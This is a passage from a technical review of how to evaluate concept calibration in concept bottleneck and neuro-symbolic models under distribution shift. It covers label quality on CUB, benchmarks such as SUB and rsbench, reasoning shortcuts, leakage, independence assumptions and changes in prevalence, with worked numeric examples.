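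Familiar concepts can appear in unfamiliar combinations. If every blue-winged bird in training also has a blue crown, an extractor may use the wing to predict the crown. In *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025), a CBM given an image of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown still predicts a blue one. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on combinations seen in training and drops of 60–80% on unseen ones, even with four times as much training data. The number of combinations an evaluator could hold out grows very quickly with the number of concepts. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) proposes an evaluation for which the amount of computation stays constant, and uses it in a study of more than 5,000 trained models.

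Finally, the relation between concepts and label can change, as in the emergency driving rule. If the images stay the same, this can change the label ECE but not the concept ECE. The test exposes concept errors that were harmless under the old rule. It best suits models with fixed rules that the evaluator can swap, since a learned inference layer keeps applying the relation it learned in training.

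### Low-level and concept-level shift

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, group shifts by their effect on the model's concept scores. A low-level shift, such as noise or pixelation, leaves the distribution of concept scores unchanged:

P_target(concept scores) = P_source(concept scores)

A concept-level shift, such as replacing water behind a bird with land, changes that distribution but not the distribution of label predictions:

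P_target(concept scores) ≠ P_source(concept scores)

P_target(label predictions) = P_source(label predictions)

Both definitions describe a model that handles the shift. Choi and colleagues also list three ways a model can fail. Noise may alter concept scores that should have stayed the same, the inference layer may mishandle scores that have rightly changed, or the concept list may lack a concept needed for consistent predictions. Their adaptation method, CONDA, has one step for each failure.

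The distinction helps locate a fault, but it is awkward for building a test set because the same noise can satisfy the first equation for one model and violate it for another. A more practical criterion is whether the true concepts have changed, as they do when a Blue Jay is given a yellow crown but not when noise is added.

An unchanged distribution of scores is also no evidence of calibration. Suppose 10% of images contain a red light, and the extractor gives a score of 0.9 to 100 of 1,000 clean images, 90 of which contain one. After heavy noise, it gives 0.9 to a random 100 images. The distribution of scores is the same, but only about 10 of those 100 images contain a red light. Finding this error requires concept labels for the noisy images.

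### Labels copied from the species

In the original CUB data, one crowd worker annotated each photograph with 312 attributes and rated the certainty of each from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). Koh and colleagues combined these by majority vote into one set of labels per species and kept only the attributes present in at least ten species. They acknowledge that a photograph may not match its species' labels when something hides a feature, or when sex or age changes the bird's appearance. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also use labels that all images of a species share. Animals with Attributes 2, another common test bed, has the same limitation. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that the dataset's 85 attributes are fixed for each of 50 animal classes.

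Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species labels with the original annotations and found that they agreed on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw a concept that the species label marks as absent, which can happen when only a minority of a species' photographs show it. In the rest, the annotator did not see a concept that the species label marks as present.

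Concept ECE depends heavily on whether the concept labels describe the species or the individual image. Suppose an extractor identifies every species correctly and outputs that species' concept labels, each exactly 0 or 1. Its concept ECE is zero against the species labels but about 0.18 against the annotations of individual images. A very low concept ECE on CUB may therefore mean only that the extractor is good at recognising species.

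The individual annotations also contain errors. Some workers marked body and tail features in photographs that show only a head. Keeping only the annotations with the highest certainty discards about 45% of the pairs and raises agreement to just 84%. The overall agreement also overstates the accuracy of the species labels, because most concepts are absent and absences are easy to agree on. For 17 attributes, Bader and colleagues looked only at images whose species label marks the attribute as present, and found that the individual annotation agreed in 57.5% of cases.

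Within the training distribution, a bird's species is at least a reasonable guide to its features, but a shift can change the features without changing the species. If an evaluator gave the yellow-crowned Blue Jay the usual Blue Jay labels, "blue crown" would count as correct. The model would then look best calibrated where it predicts the species' usual features instead of the ones in the image.

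Labels for individual images can also be incomplete. Koh and colleagues used individually annotated knee X-rays, but radiologists had assessed most of the concepts only in participants who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues marked those concepts as absent for everyone else, so a calibration test on the healthy participants would compare predictions of those concepts with assumed labels.

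### Labels copied from the clean image

An evaluator who adds mild noise to a photograph can keep its concept labels. If the noise hides a concept, the evaluator has to decide whether the label should describe what was in the scene or what is still visible in the picture.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 dashcam images contain a red light, and a black patch covers 50 of those lights. The extractor outputs 1 for the 150 images with a visible red light and 0 for the other 850. Its ECE is zero if the labels describe what is visible in the patched images, but 0.05 if they are copied from the clean images, because the extractor gave the 50 covered red lights a probability of 0.

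The choice of labels depends on how the concepts will be used. A driver needs to know whether there is a red light, even if it can't be seen, so copied labels are right for a safety test. An extractor could be calibrated against these labels by giving each of the 850 images a probability of 50/850, or about 0.06. If a user reads the concepts as a description of the evidence, the labels should reflect what is visible. Koh and colleagues use both conventions on CUB. They train on species-level concept labels, but when they simulate a user's corrections, they set any concept that is not visible to absent.

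Copied labels can also hide the use of irrelevant evidence. Saralajew and colleagues tested a concept embedding model, a CBM variant that represents each concept by a vector as well as a probability. When they blurred the body part that each concept refers to, the concept probabilities fell by only 0.034 on average, although the blur changed 19.4% of the species predictions. If the blurred images kept their clean labels, a prediction of "red belly" would be scored as correct even with the belly blurred out.

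Blurring can have side effects because a blurred patch is unlike anything in the training data. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) avoids perturbation-based tests of locality because they can introduce artefacts. Saralajew and colleagues masked random places and unrelated parts as controls, which makes their result easier to interpret.

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) compares each corrupted image with its clean version for ten corruptions. This comparison needs no labels, but it measures stability rather than calibration. If a probability falls from 0.95 to 0.6 under heavy blur, the lower value may be more appropriate.

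The safest procedure is to show people a sample of the shifted images and have them mark each concept "present", "absent" or "can't tell". The evaluator can then report calibration against the clean labels for all images, calibration against the new labels for the readable ones, and the share of "can't tell" answers at each severity. That share also limits what interventions can do. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) notes that an expert cannot correct a concept that the shift has made incomprehensible.

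### Benchmarks that supply concept labels

SUB is the most direct test of changed attributes in realistic bird images. Bader and colleagues generated two images in parallel, one of the target bird and one of a bird with the new attribute, and linked them early during generation so that the attribute carried over. For each bird-attribute pair, they made 500 images, kept the 50 that a question-answering model was most confident about, and had people check a sample. SUB contains 38,400 images covering 33 species and 32 substituted attributes, 17 of which are among the usual 112 CUB concepts. People who labelled the images picked the intended attribute 94% of the time.

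SUB measures detection well, but it can't measure calibration as it stands, because every image made for "yellow crown" has a yellow crown and the outcome is always 1. To get an ECE, an evaluator must add images with other crown colours, and the proportions then determine how common the concept is. The filter also tends to keep images in which the attribute is unusually clear. A tendency to answer "absent" can greatly affect the published scores, as with one CBM that detected the new attribute in 0.39% of images and correctly rejected the removed one in 100%.

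Synthetic scenes avoid most labelling problems, because the program that draws a scene starts from its concepts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides such generators in a suite called rsbench. Its tasks range from handwritten digits and coloured shapes to 3D traffic scenes, and users can create their own OOD splits. The suite also includes the digit tasks MNIST-Half and MNIST-Even-Odd, as well as BDD-OIA, which uses real dashcam images and has no generator. The generated images have exact labels but are simple, and good calibration on drawn shapes may not carry over to photographs.

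*ConceptScope* (2025) splits an existing test set, without adding images, by whether a concept is more or less strongly active in each image than in the average training image of the same class. Sorting images by these activations does not remove the need for concept labels, because the activations come from a model.

| Test set | What changes | Concept labels for the shifted images |
|---|---|---|
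| TravelingBirds | Background scene | Carried over from CUB |
| Coloured backgrounds (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou) | Background colour | Carried over from CUB |
| SUB | One attribute of the bird | Known for the substituted and removed attributes |
| rsbench generators | Combinations of concepts, and in some tasks the rules | Exact, from the generator |
| ConceptScope groups | Strength of a concept | Only those of the original test set |

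Reusing the original labels does the least harm when only the background changes, because the bird stays the same. The new images have CUB's existing label errors but few new ones.

Checking that predicted concepts obey known rules is not a substitute for concept labels, because misread concepts can also obey the rules. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) reports that this happened on unseen combinations, where certificates built on the predicted concepts were wrong 13.8% of the time.

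### Baselines, severities and splits

A model may be badly calibrated before any shift. For example, Koh and colleagues weight the concept loss on CUB by a factor of about nine on average to compensate for rare positives. With that weight, the loss is lowest when a concept with a true probability of 0.1 gets an output of 0.5. If we measured ECE only on shifted images, we would wrongly attribute this error to the shift.

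The baseline should match the shifted set in everything except the shift. For TravelingBirds, that means using birds pasted onto their training backgrounds, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues do, because ordinary CUB photographs lack the pasted edges. SUB's published comparison is with real CUB photographs, so a drop in performance could come partly from the synthetic look of SUB's images. Generating the same birds without the substitution would separate the effect of the synthetic look from that of the substitution. For noise and blur, the same photographs can be used with and without the corruption, which also removes random differences between samples.

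Testing at several severities shows whether calibration declines gradually or drops suddenly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues vary the share of corrupted pixels, and Zhang and colleagues set their highest severity so that accuracy falls clearly but stays above chance. At higher severities, people may also be unable to recognize the concepts in the images. For background shifts, severity can be the strength of the link between species and background, for instance 80%, 60% and 30%.

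Recalibration requires labelled data not used for training or testing. This is easy to overlook on CUB, where Koh and colleagues retrain on the training and validation images together after choosing their settings. This common practice leaves no images for recalibration. Fitting a correction on shifted images requires a separate shifted set, and the result should be reported separately because those labels may not be available in deployment. All versions of a photograph belong in the same split, as do all images of one patient. Koh and colleagues split the knee data by patient, since its 36,369 observations come from 4,172 patients.

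Results also vary more between training runs under shift. In Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's background test, the jointly trained CBM had a label accuracy of 83.6 ± 0.4% in-distribution and 32.9 ± 3.2% on the shifted set. Training with three seeds is common, but it gives a wide confidence interval for the mean. If results are roughly normal, the 95% interval is about ±2.5 standard deviations with three seeds and ±1.2 with five.

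### How many images a rare concept needs

Researchers often remove rare concepts before testing. Koh and colleagues removed eight of 18 knee concepts, including cysts, because at least 95% of the training X-rays did not show them. This is understandable when there are too few examples to learn from, but rare concepts can matter most.

Suppose cyclists appear in 2% of dashcam images, and an evaluator wants to know whether predictions near 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. To estimate that frequency to within ±0.1 with 95% confidence, the number of such predictions must be about

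1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62

If the extractor assigns a probability near 0.8 to 1.5% of the images, the test set needs 62 / 0.015, or about 4,100, images, of which roughly 80 will contain a cyclist. A margin of ±0.05 requires four times as many. In fog, the extractor may make such predictions for only 0.5% of images, which raises the requirement for a margin of ±0.1 to about 12,400. The shifted set may therefore need to be several times larger than the baseline.

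Adding extra cyclist images to the test set changes the frequency of the concept. If cyclists appear in half of the test images instead of 2%, the odds of a cyclist rise by a factor of 49, and a predicted probability of 0.8 should now be 0.995. A well-calibrated extractor would look badly underconfident unless the evaluator weights the images back to their original proportions.

It works better to use the model's predictions to choose which images to label. From 20,000 unlabelled foggy images, an evaluator could label all 100 with predictions near 0.8 and a random 1,000 of the remaining 19,900, counting each of the 1,000 as 19.9 images. This takes 1,100 labels instead of 20,000 and gives a margin of error of about ±0.08 for the high predictions. The random sample is still needed to find cyclists that the extractor missed. Evaluating a second model would require labels for the images to which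 that model gives high predictions.

These calculations assume independent images. Fifty consecutive frames of the same cyclist provide little more information than one, so for video the evaluator should count separate encounters instead of frames.

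## Why accuracy, label calibration and concept calibration come apart

A model can do well on any one of accuracy, label calibration and concept calibration but poorly on the other two. The cause determines which test reveals the problem.

### The size of a probability

Suppose an extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 in 1,000 images, and 900 of them contain one. The logit of 0.9 is about 2.2. Doubling it gives a probability of 0.988, which is still above 0.5, so accuracy stays at 90%. The ECE rises from 0 to about 0.088, the gap between the new probability and the observed frequency. Doubling all logits preserves their order, so ROC-AUC stays the same. The Brier score rises only from 0.090 to 0.098, which is easy to overlook.

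An evaluator can recognise this problem when two versions of a model have the same accuracy and ROC-AUC but different ECEs, and the one with the higher ECE gives overconfident probabilities both above and below 0.5.

The effect on labels depends on whether the inference layer receives thresholded or soft concepts. If concepts are thresholded at 0.5, the layer receives the same zeros and ones as before, so the labels do not change. If they are soft, small errors in their probabilities can compound. Suppose a label requires ten independent concepts, each with a correct probability of 0.9. The label is then true 35% of the time, but if the model predicts 0.988 for each concept, multiplying the predictions gives 88%. An error of 0.09 in each concept probability therefore produces an error of more than 0.5 in the label probability. The predicted label also changes from "no" to "yes", so label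 accuracy falls from 65% to 35% while concept accuracy stays at 90%.

### Reasoning shortcuts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a concept distribution that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the true one. Since the fit is already optimal, longer training does not remove the shortcut.

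Suppose the extractor in the driving example mistakes red lights for pedestrians and pedestrians for red lights, and always outputs 0 or 1. The table shows the results for 1,000 invented images under the usual rule (stop for either) and the emergency rule (stop only for pedestrians).

| Image shows | Images | Extractor outputs | Usual rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | 300 | Pedestrian only | Stops (correct) | Stops (wrong) |
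| Pedestrian only | 100 | Red light only | Stops (correct) | Drives on (wrong) |
| Both | 50 | Both | Stops (correct) | Stops (correct) |
| Neither | 550 | Neither | Drives on (correct) | Drives on (correct) |

Under the usual rule, label accuracy is 100% and label ECE is 0. The concepts are wrong in the 400 images that show only one of the two hazards. Only 50 of the 150 images with an output of 1 for "red light" contain a red light, but 300 of the other 850 also contain one. The concept ECE is therefore 0.15 × 0.67 + 0.85 × 0.35 = 0.40, and the same calculation for "pedestrian" also gives 0.40. Under the emergency rule, the concept errors make the label wrong too, so label accuracy falls to 60%. The model's confidence doesn't change, so label ECE rises to 0.40.

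Recalibrating each concept separately would not fix this model. A red light is present in 33% of the images where the extractor outputs 1 and in 35% of those where it outputs 0. Replacing the red-light and pedestrian outputs with their corresponding frequencies would reduce both concept ECEs to zero. However, the probability of "stop" would be between 0.43 and 0.45 for every image, so the car would never stop.

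**How many shortcuts a task allows.** Marconato, Vergari and colleagues count shortcuts by considering every mapping α from true concept combinations g to predicted ones. If β is the rule that turns concepts into a label, a mapping fits the training data when

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

One of these mappings is correct, and the rest are shortcuts. In the driving example, "neither" must map to itself because it is the only combination that allows driving on. Each of the other three combinations can map to any of the three that require stopping, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. Training on every possible combination would not rule out any of these shortcuts.

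The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the concept combinations in the training data, the training objective and the extractor's architecture. A rule that gives every combination its own label, such as y = 2c₁ + c₂, allows no shortcuts. In the driving example, the number would fall from 26 to zero if the architecture ensured that the output for "red light" could depend only on actual red lights, and likewise for pedestrians. A network that processes the whole dashcam image does not have this restriction.

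In their 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues use handwritten digits to show the effect of combinations missing from the training data. Suppose a model learns addition from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right, but it then gets 7 for the unseen sum 4 + 2. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data leaves only the correct reading.

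A second task can also narrow the options. Predicting products as well as sums does not rule out every wrong reading of the original two examples, contrary to what the survey states, because exchanging 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 leaves both the sums and the products unchanged. Also predicting whether the first digit is larger would rule out that exchange.

Complete data are not enough to prevent shortcuts. In 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model on every combination of two digits and kept only the runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of these runs had learned a shortcut, but none had when the architecture kept the concepts separate.

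That restriction failed when the training set contained only 16 of the 100 digit pairs. One method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.3% on labels and 0.2% on concepts. On dashcam images from BDD-OIA, the probabilistic system DeepProbLog scored 71% on labels and 39% on concepts. Adding concept supervision raised the concept score to 61% but lowered the label score to 68%, so choosing between the two models by label score alone would favour the one with the lower concept score.

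The survey presents a theorem showing that a model can have zero label loss and arbitrarily high concept loss when some labels are compatible with several concept combinations and the extractor is flexible enough. Concept loss has no upper limit because the log loss of a wrong prediction goes to infinity as the model's confidence in it approaches 100%.

The clearest evidence of a shortcut is a table of true against predicted concepts, which shows directly whether concepts have been swapped. In the driving example, "red light" has a ROC-AUC of 0.49, about the same as guessing, and a Brier score of 0.40, worse than the 0.23 from always predicting its true frequency of 35%.

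A few labels may be enough to find the swap. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) argues that one labelled image per digit can distinguish the correct concepts from a shortcut. This is plausible for digits, since most images of a 3 look alike. The concept "obstacle" covers much more varied images, and the survey reports that grounding through example images is not enough to prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

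Without concept labels, an evaluator can train several models to high label accuracy and compare their concepts. If the concepts differ, the labels do not determine them. Matching concepts can still be wrong, because all the models may have learned the same shortcut. Another check, concept collapse, measures whether the extractor merges different true concepts into one. It would miss the swap between pedestrians and red lights because the extractor still represents them as two separate concepts.

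### Shortcuts with a learned inference layer

Many CBMs learn the inference layer along with the concepts, so they can predict correct labels from wrong concepts if the learned layer compensates for the errors. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call these failures joint reasoning shortcuts in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*.

Some differences from the true concepts count as harmless. A model may list the concepts in a different order or use 1 for "absent", as long as the inference layer reverses these changes and then applies the right rule. A joint reasoning shortcut is any other pair of concept extractor and inference layer that fits the training labels as well as possible.

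There are many more shortcuts when the model learns the rule. For the two driving concepts, the same kind of count gives 208 joint shortcuts, compared with 26 when the rule is fixed. For the task of predicting whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones.

They also tested how a joint shortcut behaves under shift. Their training data for the odd-sum task contained odd–odd, even–even and odd–even pairs, but no even–odd pairs. A model can fit these data by encoding each digit as 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then subtracting the second value from the first. This gives the right answers of 0, 0 and 1 in training, but gives −1 for an even–odd pair, where the answer should be 1.

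The table shows a CBM's label F1 scores on the combinations in the training data and on the one missing from it. Supervising the inference layer means training it on true concepts paired with their labels.

| Supervision besides the labels | In-distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Inference layer | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

An OOD score of 0.01 is far below chance, so the model is systematically wrong. If it remains as confident as it was in training, its label ECE will be close to 1. Concept supervision alone doesn't prevent this because the inference layer can still learn a rule that works only for the concept combinations in the training data.

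The inference layer can also be tested without shifted images. Bortolotti and colleagues matched each learned concept to the annotation it correlated with most, then fed the true concepts into the inference layer. Without extra supervision, this gave an F1 score of 0.55 on in-distribution data, compared with 0.99 for the complete model. The gap shows that the inference layer does not use the concepts as people understand them.

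### Leakage

In a joint shortcut, the model can use a different set of clear-cut concepts. In leakage, small differences between concept probabilities can carry information about the label.

Suppose two equally common species each have a black wing in 60% of their photographs, so the concept can't distinguish them. A jointly trained extractor outputs a black-wing probability p of 0.61 for every photograph of species A and 0.59 for every photograph of species B. The inference layer computes 400 × (p − 0.6), which gives 4 for A and −4 for B. The sigmoid converts these to probabilities of 98% and 2% for species A. Label accuracy is 100% and label ECE is 0.02.

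The concept ECE is only 0.01 even though the extractor provides no useful information about wings, so a low concept ECE does not rule out leakage. If the extractor had output 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, the label predictions could be equally good, but the concept ECE would be 0.49.

In joint training, the concept weight λ protects only weakly against such small distortions. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* notes that the model is a black box when λ is zero. A higher λ penalizes large distortions heavily, but outputting 0.61 and 0.59 instead of 0.60 increases the average concept loss by only about 0.0002.

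One test for leakage is to threshold the concept predictions at 0.5 and measure label accuracy again. In the wing example, both species then get a concept value of 1, and label accuracy falls to 50%. A fall in accuracy does not prove leakage, because thresholding also removes legitimate uncertainty.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez use a more specific test, swapping extractors between training runs. If a second run had used 0.59 for species A and 0.61 for B, the first run's inference layer would get every label wrong when paired with the second run's extractor.

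The test finds leakage only where leaked information helps the models predict labels. On CUB, the inference layers in that study correctly predicted at least 98.2% of species from the true concepts, so leaked information could improve accuracy only slightly. This may explain why swapping changed so little there.

Training the extractor separately removes the incentive to leak, but the extractor can still learn misleading cues. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez point out that if wings always appear against a blue background, an extractor trained on concept labels may still use the background to detect wings. Leaked information can also become misleading on shifted inputs, a problem Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning.

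### The independence assumption

If the labels can't distinguish a shortcut from the correct concepts, a model could give some probability to both. A model that treats the concepts as independent usually can't do this.

Take the earlier example of two digits, each 0 or 1, where the label reveals only that they differ. If the model assigns probability a to the first digit being 1 and b to the second, then

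P(digits differ) = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

The probability that the digits are the same is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). The model is certain that they differ only when both terms are zero, which requires one of a and b to be 0 and the other 1. With a = b = 0.5, the probability that they differ is 0.5. It rises to 0.82 at a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and to 0.98 at a = 0.99 and b = 0.01. Training on the label therefore pushes the digit probabilities towards 0 and 1 without providing any evidence about which digit is which.

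van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained 20 such models on handwritten digits. All 20 learned to predict the label, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. A single run can therefore look perfectly calibrated or completely wrong on concepts, depending on its random starting point. If each run has a 55% chance of reversing the digits, five runs would all agree about 7% of the time, so comparing five runs would usually expose the ambiguity.

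Van Krieken and colleagues prove that an independent model can represent only a narrow class of ambiguities. Each true combination of concept values belongs to a set that also contains every combination some shortcut could put in its place. An independent model can give probability to every combination in the set only if some concepts have the same value throughout and the others can take any values. For instance, if the label depends only on the first concept, the model can be certain about that concept and assign 0.5 to the second.

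The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) do not have this form, because changing only one digit changes the label. In the driving example, the probability of stopping is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which reaches 1 only if a or b is 1. A model that predicts stopping with probability 1 can therefore be uncertain about one hazard but not both, so it can't represent that one of them is present but it is unclear which.

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the result as committing to one possible combination with no evidence favoring it over the others. *Moose* (2026) names two ways to represent the alternatives: an ensemble whose members learn different shortcuts, and a diffusion model that predicts the concepts jointly.

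Faronius and Dos Martires argued in 2025 that the independence assumption is not a problem for neuro-symbolic AI. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the task they used contains no shortcuts. Its label is false only when both digits are 1, so the model can learn what a 1 looks like from those examples and then learn to recognise a 0 from the mixed pairs. On this task, van Krieken and colleagues' independent model identified 99.9% of digits correctly, compared with 69% for a model that treated the four digit pairs as unrelated classes. Independence helped here because the labels determined the concepts.

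A more flexible model does not automatically represent the ambiguity either. An autoregressive model, which predicts the second digit using the first, also learned either the correct digits or the reversed ones when trained on labels in the usual way. It spread its probability over the possible combinations only when the training loss rewarded an even split between them. On the task without shortcuts, the same loss reduced its digit accuracy from 99.9% to 88.8%.

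An even split can be miscalibrated. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* treats equal probabilities as the goal because the training data cannot distinguish the combinations. In the driving table, 400 images contain exactly one hazard, and 300 of those show a red light. If a model assigns 0.5 to each hazard in these images, each probability is off by 0.25. The concept ECE over all 1,000 images is then 0.10, well below the swapped model's 0.40.

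### From calibrated concepts to an uncalibrated label

Label predictions may be miscalibrated even if every concept prediction is calibrated. Suppose an extractor gives each of two concepts a probability of 0.5 on every image in a group, and each concept is present in half of the images. If the concepts always occur together, both are present in half of the images. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.25, so the predicted probability of the label "both present" is too low by 0.25.

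Now suppose that after a shift, exactly one of the concepts is present in each image. Each concept is still present half the time, and its predictions have an ECE of zero. The label is never true, but the model still gives it a probability of 25%.

Calibrated concepts can still produce a miscalibrated label because calibration is measured for each concept separately, while the label depends on how the concepts occur together. If two concepts have probabilities p and q, the probability that both are present can be anywhere from max(0, p + q − 1) to min(p, q). This range is 0 to 0.5 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.8 to 0.9 when both are 0.9. In the second case, multiplying the probabilities, which assumes independence, gives 0.81, which is off by at most 0.09. The range widens again with more concepts. For ten concepts at 0.9, it is 0 to 0.9, while multiplying gives 0.35.

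Dependence between concepts matters only if it remains once the model has made its predictions. Yellow crowns and yellow bodies often occur together, but this causes no error in a clear photograph where the extractor is certain of both. Error is more likely when fog or an obstruction leaves several concepts uncertain, as in van Krieken and colleagues' example of a self-driving car whose view is partly blocked. The concepts may then still depend on one another, and a model that treats them as independent cannot represent that dependence.

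An evaluator can measure this dependence by taking images with similar predictions and averaging

(y₁ − p) × (y₂ − q)

where y₁ and y₂ are 1 if the concepts are present and 0 otherwise. If both concepts are calibrated in that group, the average is the amount by which the product p × q misses the true frequency of "both present". It is +0.25 when the two concepts always occur together and −0.25 when they are mutually exclusive. Low concept ECEs, a high label ECE and a value far from zero together point to this problem.

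A learned inference layer can compensate for dependence between concepts, but only while that dependence stays the same. If it trains on images where two concepts always occur together, it can learn to predict 50% for "both present" when each concept is at 0.5, which makes the label calibrated in-distribution. If the concepts then become mutually exclusive, the correct probability is 0, but the model still predicts 50%. This is a larger error than the 25% it would get by multiplying the concept probabilities.

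### Changed prevalence

When a concept becomes rarer but looks the same, the odds for every prediction of it should fall by the same factor. If the share of images with a pedestrian drops from 50% to 10%, the odds should fall by a factor of nine. A calibrated prediction of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) should then become about 0.31 (odds of 4 to 9).

More generally, if the prevalence changes from π to π′, a calibrated p should become

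p′ = p(π′/π) / [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

The same change turns 0.5 into 0.10 and 0.95 into 0.68. Even a prediction of 0.99 should fall to 0.92.

Accuracy may not reveal any of this. Suppose the extractor outputs 0.8 for half of the original images and 0.2 for the other half, and both values are calibrated. It outputs 0.8 for 80% of images with a pedestrian and for 20% of those without, so its accuracy is 80%. When only 10% of images contain a pedestrian, these rates and the accuracy stay the same, but the average prediction is 0.36 and the concept ECE rises from 0 to 0.26.

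When a concept only becomes rarer or more common, ROC-AUC typically stays the same, and the model overestimates the concept at every probability if it became rarer or underestimates it if it became more common. Doubling the logits instead makes high probabilities too high and low ones too low. The odds calculation applies only if the concept looks the same as before. If the remaining pedestrians are also smaller or further away, ROC-AUC will probably change too, and no single adjustment of the odds will be exact.

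### When calibration survives a shift

A change in the inputs does not always harm calibration. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, derive an exact condition for covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs X changes but the probability of an outcome given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. Their expectation consistency condition requires that, for every score s,

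average of P(Y = 1 | X) over source inputs with score s = average of P(Y = 1 | X) over target inputs with score s

A model calibrated on the original (source) data stays calibrated on the shifted (target) data only if the average true probability among inputs with the same score stays the same, even if the inputs look different. This follows from the definition of calibration, because the average true probability at a score is how often the outcome occurs at that score.

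Suppose an extractor gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.6 in equal numbers of dusk and rain images. The average true probability is 0.8 in the dusk images and 0.4 in the rain images, so the overall average is 0.6 and the score is calibrated. If three-quarters of the images with this score show rain after a shift, the average falls to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the score is too high by 0.1. If the average true probability had been 0.6 in both conditions, the score would have remained calibrated for any mixture of dusk and rain.

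The prevalence example can violate the condition even if every image clearly shows whether a pedestrian is present. P(Y | X) is then 0 or 1 for each image and does not change, but the share of images scored 0.8 that contain a pedestrian falls from 80% to 31%.

Expectation consistency preserves any existing error. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the inputs are numbers whose average moves from −0.5 to 0.5. The inputs −1 and 1 both get a score of 0.75 but have a true probability of 0.5. The shift changes how common each input is, but the score is 0.25 too high both before and after.

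The overall ECE can also change when the condition holds, because a shift may change how often each score occurs. Suppose predictions of 0.1 are calibrated and predictions of 0.9 are off by 0.2. If the share of images scored 0.9 rises from 10% to 50%, the ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.10, although neither score has become less reliable. Comparing the gap at each score before and after the shift separates this effect from a real loss of calibration.

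For a CBM, the condition has to hold separately for each concept and for the label. In the example with two concepts at 0.5, the condition holds for each concept when the two go from always occurring together to never occurring together, but it fails for the label "both present", whose true frequency falls from 50% to 0%. The theorem doesn't cover a new driving rule, because the rule changes the correct label for the same image.

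The true probabilities P(Y | X) are unknown, so an evaluator can't check the condition directly. Dong and colleagues estimate them with an additional classifier and use the estimates in a training loss. A simpler check is to split the original test data into known groups, such as dusk and rain, and measure calibration in each. In the pedestrian example, the ECE at a score of 0.6 is zero over all images but 0.2 within each group, so a different mix of groups could make the score unreliable. This check can only find differences between groups that the evaluator has thought to separate.

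## Measured results for models trained without concept labels

Marconato and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of concept calibration in models that learn only from labels and fixed rules. In BEARS, they tested three neuro-symbolic systems and then tried to make them less confident about concepts that the labels don't determine. Van Krieken and colleagues later used the same benchmarks in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*. Both papers report much lower concept ECEs for their methods than for ordinary models, but some of the published figures contradict each other, which limits what they can show about distribution shift.

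### Two digit tasks and a driving task

Each input in MNIST-Half is a pair of handwritten digits from 0 to 4. The digits are the concepts and their sum is the label. Ecosyste.ms' *bears*, a copy of the documentation for the BEARS code, lists the only sums in the training data: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums determine the values of the digits 0 and 1, but the other two allow three different assignments of values to 2, 3 and 4.

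| | Reads 2 as | Reads 3 as | Reads 4 as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| First shortcut | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Second shortcut | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The in-distribution test set has 420 pairs of the same kinds as the training data. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test set has 1,080 pairs of all other kinds, such as 1 + 1 or 2 + 2. These sizes are consistent with 60 examples of each kind, with 7 kinds in-distribution and 18 OOD, if 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 count as separate kinds.

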